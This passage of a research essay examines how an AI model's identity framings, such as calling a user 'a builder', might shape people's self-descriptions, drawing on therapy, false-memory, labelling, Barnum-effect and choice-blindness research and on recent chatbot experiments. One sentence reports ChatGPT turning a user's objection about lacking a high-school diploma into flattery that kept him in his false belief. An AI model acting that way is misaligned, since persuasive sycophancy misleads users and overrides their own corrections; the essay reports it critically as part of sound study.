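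Psychotherapists have evidently never agreed that the words that help a client should come from the client. *Talking Cure Models* (Marx, Benecke and Gumz, 2017) compares theories of how talking helps, including, among other things, whose talking cures. In Freud and Breuer's early theory of catharsis, the patient retells a traumatic event and puts the trapped feeling into words. In Freud's later theory, the therapist's interpretations give language to experiences the patient could not express. In the psychoanalyst Roy Schafer's theory, the patient tells a life story, and the therapist's interpretations correct and reshape it at particular points.

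Metaphors are easier to trace through a conversation than tone or emphasis, so it is easier to see who introduced them. The client may bring the metaphor. Marx and colleagues give the example of "I am a loser", and describe treatment as working on that image until it becomes less sweeping. The therapist is changing the client's self-narrative, but starts from the client's own word.

David Grove, a New Zealand therapist, went further in the 1980s with a method called clean language, designed to keep the therapist's images out of the conversation. If a client says "I'm stuck behind a wall", the therapist asks "And what kind of wall is that wall?" and lets the client discover whether it has a door. The questions can sound odd, but they show that a helper can move a conversation forward while adding very little content. They still direct the client's attention, because the therapist chose to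 ask about the wall rather than about being stuck.

In a small study by Jack Martin and colleagues (1992), clients recalled their therapists' intentional metaphors about two-thirds of the time, and rated sessions as more helpful when they recalled the metaphors from them. They best remembered metaphors that they had developed with the therapist and returned to several times. But clients may remember a metaphor without adopting it, and perhaps they rated those sessions higher because good sessions are easier to remember. If "builder" works like these metaphors, a single mention should matter less than a conversation in which the user adopts and extends it.

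### Re-authoring

Michael White and David Epston developed narrative therapy around the idea of authorship. The therapy assumes that people seek help when the stories they tell do not adequately represent what they have lived through, as Mellado, del Río and colleagues (2024) explain in *Psychotherapy focusing on dialogical and narrative perspectives*. The therapist first helps the client to externalise the problem, or talk about it as something separate from the person. "I'm a quitter" might become "quitting has been pushing you around". Therapist and client then look for events that the dominant story leaves out, and the client works these into an alternative story, which White and Epston called re-authoring.

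A narrative therapist might ask the job-changer whether they had ever wanted to leave but stayed. If so, the therapist would ask how they managed to stay and what that showed about what they valued. The client has to supply both the event and its meaning. But the therapist asks these questions on the assumption that the quitter story is incomplete, so they are not neutral. White acknowledged this, calling the therapist's position "decentred" but influential. Mellado and colleagues likewise describe therapist and client as co-authors who share responsibility for what they produce.

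It is less clear whether the new story has to be true. Locher, Meier and Gaab (2019), in *Psychotherapy*, argue that a story helps largely because the client finds it plausible, and that it should differ somewhat, but not too much, from what the client already believes. They cite a trial of two breathing treatments for panic disorder, one meant to raise the carbon dioxide in patients' blood and the other to lower it. The treatments worked equally well, although they rested on opposite theories, at least one of which was presumably wrong.

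Locher and colleagues hold that therapists should never give clients false but plausible narratives, even when those narratives work. For panic, they relay a proposal to teach the breathing exercise without the doubtful theory and ask patients to test whether it helps them. An assistant could do much the same for the job-changer by suggesting a role that involves setting something up and asking afterwards how it went, without saying that the user is a builder.

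### Agency and better mental health

The best-known evidence that a changed story can come before improvement is a 2012 study by the psychologist Jonathan Adler. *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality* (Timberlake and Fesel, 2023) describes how the study's 47 adults wrote narratives and completed a measure of mental health before starting psychotherapy and over twelve weeks of it. Adler examined the narratives for agency and coherence. Agency rose but coherence did not, and the rises in agency came before the associated improvements in mental health.

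The order counts against the simplest rival explanation, that people who feel better start telling more confident stories, but other explanations remain possible. Growing trust in the therapist might first make people feel more in charge and later relieve their symptoms, and Timberlake and Fesel point out that writing about one's experiences can improve well-being by itself.

Adler's study also does not show who supplied the theme of agency. He did not examine session transcripts, so a client who wrote "I'm learning that I can set the terms" might have been reporting a discovery or quoting the therapist. There is some reason to suspect the therapist's influence. Timberlake and Fesel say that one aim of psychodynamic therapy is for patients to come to see themselves as responsible agents instead of passive victims. They also say that participants wrote after each session, when the therapist's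 phrases would have been fresh, although McAdams and McLean say they wrote before each session.

Asking clients afterwards would probably not show whether a therapist had helped to write their story, because they might well leave the therapist out. In earlier work by Adler and colleagues, former patients in better psychological health tended to describe their therapy as a heroic fight against their symptoms, which they had won. McAdams and McLean note that these patients gave their own agency more weight than any other explanation.

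Timberlake and Fesel used session transcripts in a case study of a 28-year-old woman with avoidant personality disorder. Agency and coherence rose over her 24 sessions. Her sense that relationships met her needs fell during treatment and rose in the six months after it, possibly because she first had to notice how unsatisfying some of them were. Their measures track how her story changed, but not whether she or the therapist introduced each theme.

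### Suggested memories and suggested selves

Therapists have also supplied people with pasts and identities that did them serious harm. In *Creating False Memories* (1997), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus describes Nadean Cool, a nurse's aide from Wisconsin who went to a psychiatrist in 1986 for help coping with a traumatic event in her daughter's life. He used hypnosis and other suggestive methods, and Cool became convinced that she had repressed memories of belonging to a satanic cult and that she had more than 120 personalities, including angels and a duck. She eventually decided that the memories were false, sued him, and settled in 1997 for $2.4 million.

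Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) had by then tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an ordinary event. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood incidents, supposedly all from a relative. Three of the incidents had happened, but the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping centre at around age five, had not. In later interviews, a quarter of the participants said they remembered it, fully or in part. Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people and found a rate of 35%.

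Critics dispute what these figures mean. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews (2017) reviewed the experiments on implanted childhood memories and judged that only about 15% of participants had formed a full memory, while others accepted that the event had happened or pictured parts of it. Getting lost in a shop is also far more believable than abuse by a parent. But a few short interviews are a much weaker influence than months of therapy with someone the client trusts.

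Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast (2019) surveyed 2,326 American adults. About 9% said that a therapist had raised the possibility that they had repressed memories of abuse, and these people were about 20 times as likely as the others to report recovering such memories in therapy. Therapists may have raised the possibility mostly with people who already showed signs of abuse, so the survey can't show how many of the memories were false. Some people go for years without thinking of abuse that really happened, and what they remember in therapy may be accurate.

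The dispute over dissociative identity disorder (formerly multiple personality disorder) concerns identities as well as memories. People with this diagnosis have two or more distinct personality states, along with gaps in memory. On the trauma model, the states develop in childhood as a response to severe abuse, and therapists discover them. Nicholas Spanos (1994) and later Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (1999) argued for a sociocognitive model, in which distressed people learn from books, films and therapists' questions to understand themselves as multiple. In their account, patients aren't faking and their suffering is real, but they have been taught to organise it into a story of separate selves.

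Supporters of the sociocognitive model cite the history of the diagnosis. Clinicians had documented fewer than a hundred cases before 1970. By the mid-1980s, after the bestseller *Sybil* told the story of a woman with sixteen personalities, they had diagnosed thousands. A few clinicians made a large share of the diagnoses, and many patients showed few clear signs of separate personalities until treatment began. Defenders of the trauma model reply that clinicians used to overlook the condition and that patients hide it. David Gleaves (1996) argued that the core symptoms precede therapy, and Constance Dalenberg and colleagues (2012) found that the evidence supported a link between trauma and dissociation better than it supported the idea that fantasy-prone people imagine their trauma.

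The two sides have moved closer. Steven Jay Lynn and colleagues (2022), including researchers long associated with the sociocognitive model, proposed a framework that includes trauma as well as suggestion and other causes, such as poor sleep. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it allows that a therapist may have authored much of one patient's story and very little of another's. A record of how the patient described themselves before anyone mentioned other personalities would decide a particular case, but there usually isn't one.

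### What carries over to an assistant

Much of this applies to any conversation partner. Selective summaries can steer people whether a therapist or a language model produces them, and "I suppose so" is weak evidence of agreement in both cases. The memory research suggests particular caution about claims that trace a user's present troubles to past events they don't remember.

The findings on benefit are harder to apply to an assistant, because therapists work under conditions it mostly lacks. Therapists train for years, partly in noticing when a client says yes and means no. An assistant in a text chat can't hear a pause or a change of voice. Trainee therapists take their cases, often with recordings, to a supervisor, who can ask where a client's new self-description came from. Developers test models before release and monitor some of their use, but ordinarily nobody will review the job-changer's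 conversation.

Therapy also begins with an agreement. Timberlake and Fesel's patient had seven preliminary sessions before a treatment of planned length that focused on particular conflicts, so she had reason to expect that someone would question her account of herself. The job-changer had typed one sentence and Micky Small was working on her scripts, and neither had made such an agreement. The patient also had days between sessions when an interpretation could come to seem less convincing or a friend could laugh at it, whereas a chatbot is available to continue the story at any hour.

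A therapist who has known someone for 40 weeks can compare the label "builder" with what the person did in March. An assistant with a memory feature can make a similar comparison, but its notes may include its own earlier guesses. Most therapists also depend heavily on the client's version of events, so the difference is one of degree.

None of these safeguards is sufficient, since Cool's psychiatrist was a qualified doctor and she had agreed to treatment. Her lawsuit at least gave her a way to hold him to account for his methods. Unlike Cool and Adler's participants, chatbot users can reread the conversation if it is still saved, so the job-changer could scroll up and see who first said "builder".

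## Why people accept or reject a label supplied by someone else

When an assistant tells a user "You are a builder", the user can start using the word, let it pass, or say it is wrong. Psychologists studied this choice long before chatbots existed. Typically, people heard something about themselves from a teacher or canvasser, or read it in a questionnaire, and the researchers watched what they did next. Some of the best-known results have held up badly.

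### Tidy children and generous donors

Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to stop fifth-grade pupils, aged about ten, from littering. They repeatedly told one group of children that they were neat and tidy people, told another that they should be neat and tidy, and told a third nothing on the subject. The first group improved considerably more than the second.

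According to Cass (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, each condition was a single classroom, and the messages went on for eight days. Before they began, only 15% of the class that would be told it was tidy put their waste paper in the bin when asked. Two weeks after the messages ended, that class was still ahead, while the lectured class had slipped slightly below the one that heard nothing. So the label seems to have worked even though it was mostly false when the children first heard it.

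Miller and colleagues think exhortation often fails because it implies an insult. A child who hears "you should be tidy" can infer that the teacher thinks they are untidy. "You are tidy" contains no criticism and hides that the teacher wants something from the child. Similarly, the job-changer might resent "You should stay somewhere longer" but not dispute "You're someone who finishes things."

With one classroom per condition, a stricter teacher or a few influential children could have produced some of the difference. In a second study, seven- and eight-year-olds who were told they were able or motivated at maths improved more than children who were told they should be. But children who only got rewards or praise for solving problems also did well, so encouragement may explain part of the effect. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) later found, similarly, that eight-year-olds who had shared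 their winnings were more generous afterwards if they were told they were helpful people than if they were told sharing was a nice thing to do.

Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested labels on adults in New Haven, Connecticut. A canvasser collecting door to door for a heart charity told a random half of the people who gave that they were generous, and a random half of those who refused that they were uncharitable. The others got only a health leaflet. One or two weeks later, a different canvasser, who didn't know who had been told what, came collecting for multiple sclerosis.

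Of the donors told they were generous, 62% gave again, compared with 47% of the other donors. Their average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 70 cents, compared with 41 cents for the others. Among the people who had refused to give, those told they were uncharitable later gave 23 cents on average and the rest gave 33 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kraut suggests that people may have rejected the unpleasant label, or that they were already giving so little that they could hardly give less.

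The positive result is weaker than it looks because the second canvasser missed 38% of the donors labelled generous, but only 17% or 18% of each of the other groups. Kraut had assumed that being at home would be unrelated to the labels, but donors who had just been called generous might have seen another collector coming and decided not to answer the door. That would leave the more willing givers in the labelled group.

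Kraut also doubted that the label told people anything new. Among donors and refusers who heard no label, what they gave the first time hardly predicted what they gave the second time, which suggests that most had drawn no conclusion about themselves from a small donation. He thought the label may have led people who heard it to look at what they had just done and draw one, which requires a recent act. The canvasser's "generous" was based on a gift made a minute earlier, so it was closer to elaboration than the assistant's "builder" was.

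Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured people's self-concept directly. They asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and gave some of them a dollar for it. The paid signers were less likely to see themselves as altruistic and, two days later, to agree to help with a food drive. The dollar had given them another explanation for signing.

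An identity framing can also change behaviour when it only repeats a fact about the person. Kessler and Milkman (2016) report large field experiments by the American Red Cross in which appeals that reminded people they had given before brought in more donations.

### "Voter" and "voting"

Some psychologists suspected that the grammar of a label matters, because a noun seems to describe something more permanent than a verb does. "I am a basketball fan" sounds like a firmer commitment than "I watch basketball a lot". Bryan, Walton and colleagues applied this idea to elections in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (2011). Half the participants answered ten survey questions worded around being "a voter", and the other half answered ten worded around voting. Their theory was that the noun made voting a way to claim an identity people want.

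In a first experiment with 34 people, the noun group expressed more interest in registering, 4.4 against 3.4 on a five-point scale. Two experiments during real elections then found turnout 14 and 11 percentage points higher in the noun group. These effects are very large for a one-word change. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) note in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* that an ordinary mailed leaflet raises turnout by about half a point. They asked thousands of registered voters the same questions by telephone before the 2014 primary elections in three states and found no benefit from the noun. Their data made a benefit of more than two points unlikely.

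Bryan and his co-authors objected that many of these primaries were uncontested, and that few people care about being "a voter" in an election they have barely heard of. The objection has some force, because the theory depends on people wanting the identity at that moment. In 2011 Bryan had said in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* that labels such as "environmentalist" probably weren't desirable enough to work. Gerber's group ran a second test in 2015, during races for governor in three states and mayor of Houston, and again reported no difference.

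Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data from that second test. They argued that Gerber's group had used far too many overlapping control variables and had included people who might already have voted when surveyed. Across 270 statistical models that they considered reasonable, the median benefit of the noun was 3.6 points. It was 4.2 points among people surveyed one or two days before the election, but they found little sign of any effect among those surveyed three days before. Bryan had an obvious stake in the outcome, which he and his coauthors acknowledge. Even 4.2 points is only about a third of the original estimates.

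The next test addressed most of his objections. In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) used an online survey the day before the 2016 presidential election and committed to their analysis in advance. The noun group voted at a slightly lower rate than the verb group, but the difference could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Election | People compared | Turnout, noun | Turnout, verb |
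|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Bryan and colleagues | 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
| Gerber and colleagues | 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Gerber and colleagues | 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% |

In the 2016 experiment, the noun group's turnout was 10.7 points higher in Ohio and 9.8 points lower in California. Each state had only a few hundred participants, so swings of that size are not surprising. The first California experiment had only 88. In *The Grammar of Persuasion* (2024), Witkowska, Dołżycka and colleagues pooled 28 results from 13,376 people, all from exact or looser repetitions of the original idea. The average effect was small (0.12 standard deviations), and they had little confidence that it was stable.

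On this evidence, the difference between "You are a builder" and "You build things" probably matters very little. The voting experiments don't settle whether labels work in general, though, because survey participants were asked how much they cared about being a voter and were never told that they were one.

There is also some evidence that labelling someone with a noun can do harm. Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that when young children's attempts to help went wrong, those an adult had asked to "be helpers" were more discouraged than those asked to "help". A failure is more worrying if it reflects badly on the kind of person you are.

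### Descriptions that fit everyone

People also accept descriptions that would fit almost anybody. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer tested this on the 39 students in his introductory class. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book.

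Forer's students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5, and 34 of them gave it a 4 or a 5. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) gives the average rating as 4.3. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

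Forer thought people accept such statements because they check whether a statement is true of them, but not whether it is truer of them than of others. Nearly everyone sometimes doubts their decisions, so a student who reads "At times you have serious doubts" recognises something real. The sketch was only partly flattering, despite how psychologists often describe it. It praised the students as independent thinkers but also called them insecure inside. The students didn't accept every statement. All but one agreed that they tended to criticise themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

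The students were less careful in judging the test that had supposedly produced the sketch. All but one rated the test 4 or 5, and these ratings were not clearly related to how many statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Similarly, if an assistant's portrait of a user gets a few things right, the user may come to trust the assistant's other claims about them, including some that nobody can check.

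Forer's demonstration works so reliably that teachers still repeat it, which makes it far better established than the noun effect. Later researchers found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones, and that acceptance also depends on what people think a description is based on. C. R. Snyder (1974) gave people the same horoscope but different accounts of how it was produced. Those who believed he had used the exact day of their birth thought it fitted them best. A year of conversations is a much more impressive basis than a birthday, so people probably accept a vague archetype in ChatGPT's annual recap more readily for the same reason.

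The user's agreement is therefore poor evidence that a label describes them in particular. A better test would be to show the job-changer several portraits, each written for a different user, and ask which one was theirs. If they couldn't pick it out, "builder" would be about as informative as Forer's sketch.

### Defending answers they never gave

In the cases so far, people knew that the description came from someone else. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) led people to believe they had made a choice that they hadn't. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for the choice, and some mentioned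 features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did something similar with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a paper survey that secretly reversed the wording of two statements after each person had rated them. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original view.

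The change can outlast the conversation. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those who had also been asked to explain them. The second experiment showed the same pattern, though the same research group ran both.

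A study by Harald Merckelbach and colleagues (2011) in the Netherlands is closer to self-description. Students rated how often they had psychological symptoms, and an interviewer then asked them about two ratings he had secretly raised. More than half didn't notice. A week later, those students tended to rate the two symptoms higher than they had at first.

One explanation is that people partly infer what they think from what they appear to have said or done, as the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in his self-perception theory. Having to give reasons for the inferred view then strengthens it, because the person has now thought of reasons to hold it.

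An assistant would come closest to these experiments if it attributed its own idea to the user. "As you said, you get restless once things are running" would be false mirroring if the user had said no such thing. "You are a builder" doesn't pretend to repeat anyone's words, so it should be easier to spot, and users can scroll up to check. The findings about reasons could apply to either reply. If the assistant's next question is "When did you first notice that you love building things?", the user has to search their past for evidence in favour of the label. An attentive listener draws out this sort of interpretation anyway, but here the assistant has chosen which interpretation the user will look for. (People may also simply forget which ideas came from an AI, which is a different kind of error.)

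### Metaphors for crime and for the mind

A metaphor can affect what someone concludes without stating the conclusion. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. The two versions were identical except that one described crime as a "beast" ravaging the city and the other as a "virus". The readers were then asked what the city should do. Catching and punishing criminals was suggested by 71% of those who read about a beast and 54% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly suggested reforms to deal with the causes of crime. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most said the crime statistics had.

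The proposed explanation is that people apply what they know about one thing to another. People hunt a beast, but with a virus they look for the source and try to stop it spreading. "Builder" might work similarly, making a fourth move look natural because builders finish a job and leave. If the assistant had compared the job-changer to a plant that keeps getting repotted, staying put might have seemed wiser.

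Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) disputed the result after running four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report without metaphor and, in two of the experiments, asked people for their views before they read it as well as after. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so the old answer options no longer separated people well. With updated materials, they found the effect again. Both sides could be right if the effect is small and depends on which policies people can choose from. The experiments also concerned a city none of the participants had heard of, whereas people know much more about their own jobs.

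Mark Landau and colleagues (2014) tested metaphors people applied to themselves. Students who pictured their path to graduation as a journey reported stronger intentions to study and put more effort into academic tasks than students who pictured it in other ways. In one study, the benefit appeared in an exam up to a week later. This is closer to what an assistant might do with a life story, but the metaphor described a goal the students already had.

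*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) proposes that chatbots may become a metaphor for people. The title is Capraro's term for the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People might infer this from a model's ability to talk like a person. The vocabulary could also spread until people find it natural to say that they "hallucinated" a memory or were merely completing a pattern. Capraro accepts some of these comparisons, since people do predict and imitate, but considers it a bias to treat a partial resemblance as a general account of the mind.

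Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He expects some people to resist it, including those with religious or humanistic views of the mind, and nurses, therapists and others who regularly see in their work what language leaves out. If his hypothesis is correct, people could absorb an identity framing from the technology even if an assistant never says anything about them.

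### Holding on to a self-view

The psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory offers an explanation for why people reject labels. It holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they see themselves negatively. A stable self-view helps them predict how others will treat them and decide how to act, and someone who sees them quite differently makes both harder.

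Swann and Craig Hill (1982) recruited students who saw themselves as dominant or submissive. An accomplice worked with each student, then told some of them that they seemed to be the opposite. Those who had a chance to respond acted even more dominant or submissive, in line with how they saw themselves, and their self-ratings hardly changed. The self-ratings of those who had no chance to respond moved further towards the accomplice's opinion.

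Swann and Robin Ely (1984) tested what happens when a person's self-view conflicts with someone else's expectation. They gave interviewers false information about the woman they were about to meet, suggesting, for example, that she was an extravert when she saw herself as an introvert. They varied how certain the interviewers were, and chose some women who were certain of their self-views and others who were not. Mostly, the women's behaviour led the interviewers to see them as they saw themselves. The women came to act as the interviewer expected only when the interviewer was certain and they were not.

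People with poor opinions of themselves are the hardest test of the theory. Swann and colleagues (1992) let students choose which of two supposed evaluators to meet, one who had rated them favourably and one who had rated them unfavourably. Most of the students who thought badly of themselves chose the unfavourable evaluator. In an earlier study (1987), people with low opinions of their social skills felt better after favourable feedback but judged unfavourable feedback to be more accurate.

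Constantine Sedikides (1993) gives a reason to doubt that this motive is usually the strongest. When he let people choose which questions to ask themselves about their own traits, they mainly chose ones likely to produce a flattering answer. The wish to confirm what they already believed was the second strongest influence, but much weaker. The two findings are fairly consistent if people generally welcome praise but a firm self-view limits how much of it they believe.

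These results suggest when a label should fail. If the user has no settled view on the subject, there is nothing for the label to contradict. If the view is weak, a confident speaker may shift it. A firm contrary view should defeat the label, provided the user notices the contradiction and has a chance to object. For the job-changer, the predictions would be roughly these:

| What the user already believes | Likely response to "You are a builder" |
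|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about why they move | Accepts it, perhaps without much thought |
| "I like starting things", held firmly | Accepts it, and little changes |
| "Maybe I'm a quitter" | May change their mind, especially if the assistant sounds sure |
| "I'm a quitter", held firmly | Rejects it, or enjoys the compliment without believing it |

Given the last row, "Thanks, that's kind of you" should not count as adopting the label. The third row is the most worrying, because people often bring a problem to an assistant when they are unsure about it, and assistants can sound certain even when they have little evidence.

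None of these experiments used a conversation partner that could answer every objection. When Allan Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT treated that as a point in his favour. A chance to reply helped Swann and Hill's students hold on to their views of themselves, but it may help much less when every doubt gets a persuasive response. Swann and Steven Predmore (1985) found that people also resisted feedback that contradicted their self-view better if they could then talk to a partner who saw them as they saw themselves.

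### Users who correct the chatbot

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers recent evidence on whether people push back in this way. The researchers studied 22,374 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service where people chat and role-play with invented characters. A language model sorted these into themes that the researchers had developed by hand. In 693 posts and comments, about 3%, users discussed how a chatbot had described or referred to them.

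Some of these users corrected the chatbot, mostly on facts they had no doubt about. One kept editing a character's messages because it called them "she". Another grew tired of characters treating them as an AI, and added to their profile that they were a human being with blood and bones. A user who was 5 feet 5 inches tall complained that a character said he towered over them, even though they had specified that he was shorter. These corrections fit Swann's theory, though anybody would correct such plain mistakes.

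Users welcomed descriptions that suited them. One had mentioned gaining weight and was pleased when the chatbot's characters called the user's curves beautiful. The user had raised the subject, but the chatbot supplied the compliment. Another user had given her persona an hourglass figure with a tummy. The chatbot reduced this to "curves", and she decided that was close enough. Swann's experiments mostly used labels that flatly contradicted a self-view, so they provide little evidence about when people accept an approximate label, which may be more common.

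The most distressing example involved a doubt the user already had. In a role-play about infidelity, a character told a user that they hadn't been enough for it, and the user realised they were crying. The user presumably knew that the cheating partner was fictional, and they put their reaction down to low self-esteem, so the line probably hurt because it matched something they half believed. A few other users tried out identities of their own. One, who had already been questioning their gender, supplied the framing by asking the chatbots to use "he" and "him". The chatbots did so, and the user found that it felt amazing and concluded that they were trans.

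Ma and colleagues interpret the posts through Stella Ting-Toomey's theory of how people negotiate identities in unfamiliar cultural settings, and did not set out to test Swann's. Their data are also limited to what people chose to post on a forum, without the chat logs. Users who quietly accept a label have less reason to post about it than users whom a character keeps calling "she". Most of the conversations were also role-play, in which users can rewrite a character's lines and expect to direct the story. Someone who asks an assistant for career advice may not think of its reply as something they can edit.

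## Experiments on AI and users' descriptions of themselves

An ideal experiment on authored self-narratives would randomly split a group of job-changers in two. An assistant would tell one half that they are builders and repeat the other half's own words back to them, and months later researchers would ask everyone how they describe themselves. The researchers below measured only parts of this. Some compared people's self-ratings before and after a conversation with a model, or looked for the model's words in what people wrote next. Others had a model rewrite people's stories in the first person, or tested whether people could remember a week later which ideas had come from AI.

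### Self-ratings before and after a chat

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, tested whether people see themselves as more like a chatbot after talking to it. They had 92 American adults rate themselves on 20 traits, talk to GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes, and rate themselves again. Twelve traits were desirable, such as generous, cheerful and organized, and eight were undesirable, such as cranky, jealous and stingy. Participants rated each trait on a slider from 0% ("not at all") to 100% ("extremely").

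A random half of the participants chose from a list of personal topics, with questions such as what they would do with unlimited time and money. The other half had impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. GPT-4o had instructions to answer in short, conversational sentences but no particular character to play.

To measure the personality that GPT-4o displayed by default, the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each participant's self-ratings were from the model's:

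$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{20} |p_i - m_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the person's rating on trait $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who matched GPT-4o on 18 traits and differed by 0.3 on each of the other two would have a distance of 0.6.

In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832. In the impersonal group, it fell from 4.545 to 4.384, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two drops was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

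The effect in the personal group was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = -0.216). Spread over 20 traits, that is less than two points per trait on a 100-point slider. People's answers also changed for other reasons. Across both groups, the average participant moved each rating up or down by nearly eight points, and most of those changes cancelled out instead of bringing participants closer to GPT-4o.

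Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 (72%) said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this to mean most were unaware of the influence. That may be right, but hardly anyone would notice a shift of two points on a slider, and some of the 33 may not have shifted at all.

The researchers also searched all 1,919 turns of conversation for the traits on the questionnaire and found only 13 that mentioned one. GPT-4o rarely told people that they were generous or cranky, so such labels explain almost none of the change in their ratings. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when an assistant says "You are a builder."

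The search relied on keywords, so it does not rule out other identity framings. If a user described looking after a friend and GPT-4o answered "You clearly care a lot about people", the search would have missed it, though the remark could easily lead the user to rate themselves as more affectionate. Li and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o made such remarks.

The researchers' explanation is that people infer a conversation partner's traits from the partner's writing, then partly apply those traits to themselves. They based the experiment on work by Christopher Welker and colleagues (2024), who found that two people's views of themselves converge even during a short conversation. The GPT-4o experiment could show a change only in the users, because the researchers did not measure the model again after each chat.

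### Other explanations for the shift

GPT-4o described itself as very nice, giving itself 87% for trustworthy and 9% for jealous. Anyone who feels better about themselves after a pleasant conversation will therefore rate themselves more like GPT-4o, whoever they were talking to. Several of the personal topics seem likely to have that effect, including an accomplishment that made the participant proud, what they were most grateful for, and their most treasured memory. Writing about these topics in a diary might have moved the ratings just as much.

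The average ratings that Li and colleagues published allow a rough check. The undesirable traits don't help, because participants' averages fell on all eight and GPT-4o had rated itself lower than they had on every one. Both explanations predict that. They make opposite predictions only for desirable traits on which participants started above GPT-4o, and four traits clearly fit that description:

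| Trait | GPT-4o | People before | People after | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% | More desirable |
| Organized | 68.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% | More desirable |
| Affectionate | 65.6% | 69.5% | 68.7% | Towards GPT-4o |
| Loyal | 81.4% | 85.3% | 83.3% | Towards GPT-4o |

Two traits moved in each direction, and only loyalty changed by as much as two points. The averages also combine the personal and impersonal groups, so they are inconclusive. A better test would give different chatbots different personalities. If people who talked to a gloomy, disorganised chatbot then rated themselves as gloomier and less organised, a general lift in mood could not explain it. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o's default personality and suggest varying it in future work.

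The researchers also had no group that only filled in the questionnaire twice. The impersonal group partly makes up for this. People may answer more steadily the second time, which could shrink the distances by itself, but this should have happened in both groups. It is harder to tell how much of the personal group's change came from talking to GPT-4o and how much came from thinking about themselves for ten minutes.

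Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts (r = 0.245). But participants could stop any time after five minutes and ten turns, so those who were enjoying themselves may have stayed longer and also come away with a better opinion of themselves. People whose ratings moved further towards GPT-4o did report enjoying the conversation more. Li and colleagues propose that becoming more like the chatbot helped people read its personality accurately, and that this gave them a sense of seeing the world the same way, which they enjoyed. But they measured all of these after the conversation, so the enjoyment could just as well have come first.

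The participants in the personal group also became slightly more like one another. The average distance between any two of them fell from 5.319 to 5.065. The reported significance (p < 0.001) is overstated because the test treats 1,035 pairs as independent when they all come from the same 46 people. Li and colleagues worry that the effect could add up if millions of people keep talking to the same model. That is possible, but they collected follow-up self-ratings only once, right after the conversation, and they themselves describe the shift as short-term. It could well have been a change in the working self-concept that faded within hours.

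### A shift in values that soon faded

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a stronger comparison group and tested whether the effect lasted. Their 200 American participants read, one at a time, three real dilemmas posted online and wrote advice to each poster. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner would prefer to live.

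After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with various values and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The ratings are therefore self-descriptions, but of participants' values rather than their traits or life stories.

Participants encountered AI only in the second dilemma. A randomly chosen 150 discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, each instructed to be a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations on the same screen. Everyone worked alone again on the third dilemma.

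The main score measured how much weight people gave to personal values compared with social ones:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

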